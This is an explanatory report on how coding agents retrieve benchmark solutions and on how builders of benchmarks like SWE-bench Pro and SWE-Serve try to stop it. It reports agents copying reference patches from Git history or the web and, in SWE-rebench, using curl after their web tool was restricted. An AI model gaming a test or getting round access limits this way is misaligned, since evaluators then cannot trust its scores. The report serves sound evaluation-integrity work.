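Williams and colleagues tested whether agents could look up recent fixes in an open-book pilot before the main evaluation on SWE-Serve, their set of SGLang tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and two related models, Terra and Luna, each attempted all 53 tasks with unrestricted network access, once at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

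The team recorded an external fetch whenever an agent requested information from a public host outside its test environment. They counted a fetch as a confirmed retrieval only if the recorded output contained content from the task's own pull request or a file from the original project that the reference fix changes.

| Effort | External fetch by at least one model | Confirmed retrieval by at least one model | Sol | Terra | Luna |
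|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 54.7% | 32.1% | 13.2% | 17.0% | 15.1% |
| High | 34.0% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Medium | 17.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

The last three columns show each model's rate of confirmed retrieval. At extra-high effort, at least one model fetched something external on 29 of the 53 tasks and retrieved task-specific material on 17. At medium effort, at least one model retrieved task-specific material on only two tasks. Sol's rate was higher at high effort than at extra-high effort, but only by one task.

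These counts could be too low, because an agent can learn a lot from material that doesn't meet the definition, such as a similar feature in vLLM or a discussion of the change. They could also be slightly too high, because an older version of a file seems to qualify even if it lacks the fix. The pilot also left out the models' maximum effort setting, which produced their best scores in the main evaluation.

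Williams and colleagues do not report how much the retrieved material raised the scores. Sol at extra-high effort was confirmed to have retrieved material on seven tasks. Those retrievals raised its score by at most 13.2 percentage points, and by that much only if it would otherwise have failed all seven.

### Would the agent have failed without the fix?

An agent may look up the fix for a task it could have solved alone, perhaps to save time or check its work. The best evidence comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. A leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so it had not needed about two-thirds of the copied solutions. The other 114 tasks make up 15.6% of the benchmark's 731. The model may have failed some of these by chance, because agents do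 not solve exactly the same tasks each time.

An audit at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, points to a similar proportion (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). A second model reviewed 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without being shown which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. Cursor then removed the project history, restricted internet access and repeated the test. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 103 tasks. The audit implies that about 400 of the original successes involved retrieval, so the model could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without it.

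Even so, lookups can badly distort comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8's lead over the older Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points under ordinary conditions to 6.0 under the stricter ones. GPT models' scores generally fell less under the stricter conditions in Cursor's tests. SWE-Serve's pilot included only GPT models, so it may understate how often other models would have looked up SGLang fixes.

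Closing the network also keeps agents from reading documentation, which could explain part of these drops. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on video game code, checked what they had downloaded. Its developers ran five combinations of model and agent program with the network open and closed, on tasks derived from public projects. Four of the five retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with the network open. In the runs that people inspected, agents had reused that code directly. But there were only 20 such tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

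### Later history left in the environment

An agent without web access can still find a recent fix if it is already on the test machine. Restoring a project's files to their state before the fix can leave later commits in the Git history, where ordinary Git commands can display them.

In June 2026, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues reported in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* that the public SWE-bench Pro environments contained later repository history, where agents could look up fixes. They ran each model five times on the original environments and on cleaned copies with identical files but no later history. Internet access was off throughout, so the lookups they found came only from the stored history.

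| Model | With later history | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | −0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.4% | 45.8% | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the last three changes are probably noise. Scores for most of the other models Gupta and colleagues tested also changed little. The exceptions moved enough to change the ranking. Qwen3-Coder Next fell from just ahead of Opus 4.6 to behind Haiku 4.5. Training contamination, by contrast, barely changed the order of models in Xiao and Cheng's comparison.

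The difference between models partly reflects how often they inspect a project's history without being told to. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history before editing, its score on the original environments rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without that instruction, it scored 49.7% on the cleaned environments. They did not try the instruction on the cleaned environments, so some of the gain could have come from legitimate older history. Still, a model that gains nothing from leftover history under one prompt may gain a lot under another.

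This may also explain why the two studies conflict. Cursor found that Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro without access to the history or the web, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured a loss of nearly seven points from closing the history alone. The studies used different agent programs, and Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. For example, agents tried to find the fix more often when told to keep working without stopping.

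The problem also affected benchmarks other than SWE-bench Pro. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models read the developers' patches in the history supplied with SWE-bench Verified. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found the same problem in SWE-bench Multilingual, where the software that built the environments had cleaned the history only for Python projects. Agents could take a pull request's number from the task description and search the history for it. Zheng and colleagues compared eight models' scores before and after removing the later commits. None scored higher afterwards, and the largest fall was 8.0 points, for Claude Opus 4.7.

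SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from their environments, but this did not change copies that testers had already downloaded, including Cursor's. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), published in October, reports that the SWE-bench Verified environments no longer contained later history but the SWE-bench Pro environments still did.

### Closing the routes, and what it costs

The simplest way to stop web lookups is to turn off the network. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes doing this in Epoch's own tests, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 does the same while the agent is working. A partial block is more convenient but lets more lookups through. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking five GitHub addresses and warns that more capable models may find a way around the Center's safeguards. One agent in Cursor's tests found a copy of SWE-bench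 on another site that included the hidden tests and the reference fix.

The block must also be outside the agent's control, so the network itself has to refuse the connection. *Arctic-SWE* points out that an agent can read and remove settings that merely tell programs to send their traffic through a filter.

A closed network makes the test less realistic by blocking material that engineers read all the time, such as papers, bug reports and the manual for a GPU library. When the test is used to predict how well a model would do new AI development work, this drawback has to be weighed against the benefit of hiding the merged fix. Hiding the fix makes the test more realistic, because nobody has yet published the solution to a new problem inside a laboratory.

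Benchmark builders also choose how much of a repository's history to remove. Epoch AI deletes everything after the original issue and keeps the rest. Cursor and CAIS replace the whole history with a single commit and restore the original only for grading. Replacing everything is safer because no stray branch or tag can preserve a later commit. But it also removes earlier commits, which an agent would have in a real project and could often use to learn why the code is written as it is. Zheng and colleagues found that disconnecting the copy from GitHub is not enough, because the later commits are still stored locally.

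ML infrastructure tasks often require downloads. An agent working on SGLang, for example, may have to start a server with a real model, whose files can be very large. Williams and colleagues therefore allowed access to Hugging Face and blocked the rest of the public web, including the source repositories. Cursor allowed only package registries, the sites from which programmers install software.

Every permitted site is also a possible source of answers. Hugging Face hosts models and benchmark datasets, including the dataset that Zheng and colleagues released. A package registry may offer a later release of the project being tested, which contains the fix. For a vLLM task, the filter would have to block newer versions of vLLM but allow the packages that vLLM needs.

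An agent can also get hints from software installed in the environment. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data, but the installed copy was newer than the fix. When the bug did not appear, the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

Because any of these barriers can fail, some testers also read the record of what each agent did. Williams and colleagues audited every run in the main SWE-Serve evaluation. Agents tried to reach forbidden material, but the network blocked every attempt, so the team did not have to discard any runs. The evaluation ran 31 combinations of model and effort level on 53 tasks, with three attempts each, and produced nearly 5,000 records, many of them more than 100 steps long. At this scale, testers need software or another model to do most of the reading, and either can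 make mistakes. Auditors can also find a downloaded patch more easily than they can tell whether the agent needed it.

### What the refreshed benchmarks do

SWE-rebench uses tasks from the previous month, but agents have still copied the solutions. In a 2026 talk on the benchmark, Badertdinov describes how Claude Code found a later commit in a project's history and copied the patch. The team removed the later history but kept the earlier commits, which can legitimately help an agent understand the project.

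Claude Code then used its web tool to retrieve the original issue and the pull request discussion. After the team restricted that tool, the agent still had network access and got the same discussion with `curl`, a standard command for downloading web pages. It also read the developers' tests from the current version of the project.

The SWE-rebench team now analyses runs after they finish, and at the time of the talk it was still developing further controls. The examples all involve Claude Code, which the leaderboard lists only for reference, but Badertdinov expects Codex and other agents to behave similarly. Because outside teams can submit their own results to SWE-bench-Live, the protection against lookups there may differ between entries. A reader comparing two entries therefore has to know what each agent could access, even though the task dates are the same.

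## What protects a task set besides recency?

Choosing a newer fix or turning off web access limits a model's exposure, but the answer is still public. Benchmark builders can avoid this by using private code or by writing changes nobody has made before. Both take far more work than checking a date, especially in ML infrastructure. Marking or locking the released files is easier.

### Private and held-out tasks

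In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to keep tasks out of training data through licensing and secrecy. (They work at Scale AI and are not the team behind InfraDev.) Their 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects with copyleft licences, which they expect commercial developers to avoid for legal reasons. Scale keeps another 858 tasks from 12 other copyleft projects private. The remaining 276 come from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from startups, and it publishes scores for these but not the tasks.

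Copyleft licences protect a task set only if model developers respect them. Lozhkov and colleagues removed copyleft code from their dataset, but OpenAI still found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro. It found less than in SWE-bench Verified. Licensing may be one reason for the difference, but the size of the fixes is another. The average reference fix in SWE-bench Pro has 107 lines across four files, which is much harder to reproduce from memory than the two-line Django login fix. Licensing wouldn't protect a benchmark built from vLLM and Transformers, because both have permissive licences.

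Holding out tasks from public projects gives only partial protection, because the original fixes are still on GitHub. Scale keeps private its selection of changes, the rewritten descriptions and the tests. Comparing a model's public and held-out scores can help detect training on the released tasks, which should raise the public score more. Training on ordinary pull requests could raise both scores, and the comparison would not reveal it. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the held-out results will not appear on its public leaderboards.

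Only the startup tasks have fixes that were never public, and every model did worse on them.

| Model | Public tasks | Startup tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The public scores in this table come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2. Sonnet 4 also has a public score of 42.7% from runs with looser limits. Subtracting 9.1% from that score would make the gap look four times as large.

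Chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. GPT-5's drop is more than three times its standard error of about 2.7 points, although Opus 4.1's is less than twice its standard error. But the startup tasks come from different companies, with their own rules and styles, and may be harder. Deng, Da and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of enterprise code. Without a model that had seen neither set, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to memorization.

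Newer models score higher, but they also do worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, copied Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 43.4% on the startup tasks, 15.7 points below its public score. Muse Spark 1.1 led both leaderboards, though its private score was 10.0 points below its public one. The best private score has risen from under 20% to over 50% in about a year, and memory of the public fixes cannot explain that rise.

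Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a smaller private benchmark of ten tasks on code licensed from companies. One task is to fix how a billing service charges tax under rules that differ by customer. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, and GPT-6 Astra had 33.8%. Each model attempted each task eight times, but ten tasks are too few to rank the models because the choice of tasks alone could give these scores a standard error of up to 15 points.

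Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are fair. And anyone testing a hosted model has to send it the private code, so the protection lasts only if the developer doesn't train on it. For ML infrastructure, the code would have to come from a company with its own training or serving system. OpenAI has such code and tests its models on it, but other laboratories are unlikely to give theirs to a benchmark builder. A company's private version of vLLM would be easier to get, though most of it would match the public version.

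### When the grading rewards memory

SWE-bench Pro's protection matters less if its tests are wrong. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, after the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each of these and judged 249 broken, while AI agents and a researcher counted 200 in a parallel review.

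Only some of these faults make a task harder. For about 69 of the 249, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. The other 180 mostly had tests that required unstated details, or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. A model that failed all 180 could score at most 75.4%, so the model with 80.3% must have passed at least 36 of them. It may have remembered the fixes, looked them up or guessed well. Lookup is a strong possibility, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%, just under that maximum, when Cursor blocked access to the web and the project history.

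An earlier audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, examined 100 randomly chosen tasks, with Claude doing some of the analysis. The most common problem it found was tests that were too lenient. One task requires that users be able to register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another task, from the feature-management tool flipt, has tests that require a mistake in the original code, where an "is not one of" check behaves like "is one of". An agent can therefore pass by remembering the original code, but not by following the instructions.

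Deng, Da and colleagues tried to prevent such unfairness by adding a list of requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests expect. When they removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The models could seldom supply the missing details from memory. GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro similarly couldn't supply them for Megatron-LM.

### New changes to existing code

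A benchmark builder can also invent a new code change for an existing public codebase. DeepSWE (Huang, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) has 113 such tasks from 91 repositories. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that no project ever merged these changes. The DeepSWE team wrote the tests by hand from each task's specification, so that the tests would check what the software does rather than how one developer wrote it. A language model then audited the tests. Agents have no web access and only one tool, the command line.

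The tasks have no merged fix for a model to memorise, yet scores are high. Models from four developers (Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on version 1.1. With 113 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the benchmark can't rank them. The scores do show that current agents can complete most tasks of this kind without having seen the answer, which is some evidence against the idea that high scores come mainly from memory.

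Vrdoljak and colleagues, at the freelance platform Toptal, describe how they built a harder set of 100 tasks. An engineer who knows a codebase submits a short draft with the exact starting commit, the request and a grading plan, and builds the task only after a reviewer approves the draft. Engineers may not use a bug that someone has already fixed in public. They may use AI to set up the environment, but not to think of the task or write the solution.

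The grader must give full marks to the reference solution and no marks to an unchanged copy of the project. For many tasks, the team also wrote trick patches, such as one that edits the tests, and checked that the grader rejected them. The team compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. They also watch the original projects in case a maintainer makes the same change later.

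Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, but these figures include partial credit. Only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's attempts and 23.4% of Astra's earned full marks. The team had deliberately kept tasks that current models found hard, so the low rates don't show how a model's score changes without memorised fixes.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also ranks differently on the two sets. It is in the leading group on DeepSWE but scored 32.5% here, sixth of seven. Neither set has published fixes that a model could recall, so grading, tools and choice of tasks can alone produce large differences between benchmarks. This is another reason not to treat the gap between SWE-bench Pro's public and startup tasks as a measure of contamination.

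Basing tasks on new changes doesn't make the repository less familiar to a model. Vrdoljak and colleagues accept that the models have probably trained on the surrounding code. Some of their tasks also start from long-standing open issues, where users may already have discussed a solution.

Another design, *SWE-Future* (2026), generates tasks from forecasts of what a project will need next, to avoid reusing its past pull requests. This should be cheaper than hiring experts, but a change predictable from public history may be easier for a model trained on that history. If the forecast is right, the maintainers will also eventually publish a real solution.

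Builders can also ask for something that no pull request contains. SWE Atlas, for example, includes 124 questions about how a codebase behaves, some of which require running the program. Raghavendra and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave a complete answer 40.8% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini scored lower on disguised codebases, which suggests that familiarity can still help. Explaining a codebase well also doesn't show that a model can write a working change.

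### Could experts write new ML infrastructure tasks?

The existing task sets cover little ML infrastructure. Williams and colleagues list no GPU tasks in either DeepSWE or SWE-bench Pro. ExpertCrowd-SWE recruits specialists in compilers, backend systems, databases and operations, and gives each agent about two processor cores and no network access.

The main obstacle to inventing new tasks like SWE-Serve's is proving that the changes work, which for most of them would require an H100 GPU. A merged SGLang change comes with evidence from the project's reviewers and users. For an invented change, a task writer has to produce all the evidence, including tests that fail when the change gives wrong numbers or saves no memory. In InfraDev's source projects, the developers' own tests often missed such problems. Size is a smaller obstacle, since the median reference solution in ExpertCrowd-SWE changes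 471 lines, not far below SWE-Serve's 553.

Machine time for trial runs looks affordable. ExpertCrowd-SWE requires authors to run a frontier model on each task five times. Five runs would take less than four GPU-hours at SWE-Serve's average of 43 minutes per attempt. For a task like InfraDev's, which occupies eight GPUs, they would take about 29 GPU-hours at GPT-6 Sol's speed. Revisions would multiply these figures, but a laboratory or chip company could easily pay for the machine time.

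Expert time is probably the tighter limit. Thirty-nine engineers wrote tasks for ExpertCrowd-SWE, but the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them. Reviewers rejected some submissions because the engineers who wrote them had never tested their solutions. Toptal has a network of more than 30,000 specialists, but far fewer people could correctly change how Megatron-LM handles communication between GPUs, and AI companies compete to hire them. It seems feasible to collect 20 or 30 such tasks, but not several hundred.

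### Testing before the tasks are public

New tasks give the best protection if the tester uses them before publishing them. ExpertCrowd-SWE comes close to this. It tested seven models between October 1 and 10, 2026, and published the benchmark in November. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and half of the tasks start from commits dated September 4 or later, so the newest lines in their starting code were written after the release.

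The team then released 24 tasks and kept 76 for testing future models. Those 76 are no longer completely secret, because the agents sent their contents to the model providers during the October runs. A stricter tester would use each task for one round of models and then publish it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra were released eight weeks apart. If one developer kept up that pace, testing each new model on 100 fresh tasks would take about 650 tasks a year. Reusing private tasks is the only practical choice for ML infrastructure, and it relies on providers keeping test traffic out of their training data.

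### Canary strings and protected files

A canary string is a unique piece of text that a builder puts in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for it and delete the files that contain it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, the model probably trained on some of those files. Williams and colleagues put a canary in each SWE-Serve task, following the earlier benchmarks BIG-bench and Terminal-Bench. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canaries and that builders password-protect their releases, which stops web crawlers from reading them.

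These measures cost almost nothing, even for tasks that need GPUs. But someone can repost a solution without the canary string, or share the password. More importantly, a canary doesn't cover the original pull request or later copies of SGLang that include the fix. Builders could publish a list of source pull requests for developers to exclude from training, but the fix would remain in ordinary snapshots of the project.

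*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) has the same weakness. Its builders turn real commits into requests worded like a user's, so an agent can't find the original discussion by searching for the task's text. They also offer optional canaries and plan to replace released versions over time, but they acknowledge that a model may still have seen the original code. Rewording alone barely changed scores in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

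Canaries and passwords suit invented tasks much better, because when an expert writes a change that exists nowhere else, the builder controls every copy of the solution at release.

### Do invented tasks lose what made real changes attractive?

Specific Labs objects that even well-designed tasks written by experts are not the work that engineers at real companies have to do. For an invented task, there is only the author's word that anyone has the problem or would keep the solution. A merged vLLM change solved a problem that somebody had, and the project's maintainers thought the result worth keeping.

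The objection is strongest where task authors aim for difficulty. Vrdoljak and colleagues encourage task authors to combine two kinds of work, such as concurrency and logging, because tasks with only one are usually too easy. A score on these combined tasks is weak evidence of what share of a project's ordinary work an agent could do.

Benchmarks made from real changes are already partly artificial. InfraDev's task descriptions are rewritten pull requests, some SWE-Serve tasks combine several changes, and both benchmarks exclude most of the changes their projects merged. If the descriptions aren't rewritten, tests taken from a pull request can reject good solutions. This is partly why OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

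Starting from open issues is a good compromise, since users have asked for the change and nobody has made it. After retiring a task, its author could submit the solution to the project. If maintainers merged most of these submissions, there would be about as much reason to consider the tasks realistic as there is for mined ones.

### Which measure closes which route?

Private code is the only measure in the table that can close three of the four routes, but it is also the hardest to obtain for ML infrastructure. New changes to public code close two routes, but a model can still draw on its familiarity with the project. No measure stops a model from using what it learned in training about the underlying idea.

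| Measure | Training on the fix | Codebase familiarity | Earlier public material | Lookup during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | Closed if the cutoff is accurate | Open | Open | Open |
| Closed-book test | Open | Open | Open | Closed if no copy is within reach |
| Memorisation screening | Catches close copies | Open | Open | Catches close copies |
| Altered repository | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open | Perhaps narrowed |
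| Held-out tasks from public code | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Tasks from private code | Closed unless the developer trains on test traffic | Mostly closed | Open | Closed |
| New changes to public code | Closed until a solution is published | Open | Open | Closed until a solution is published |
| Canaries and passwords | Narrowed, for released files only | Open | Open | Passwords hide released files only |
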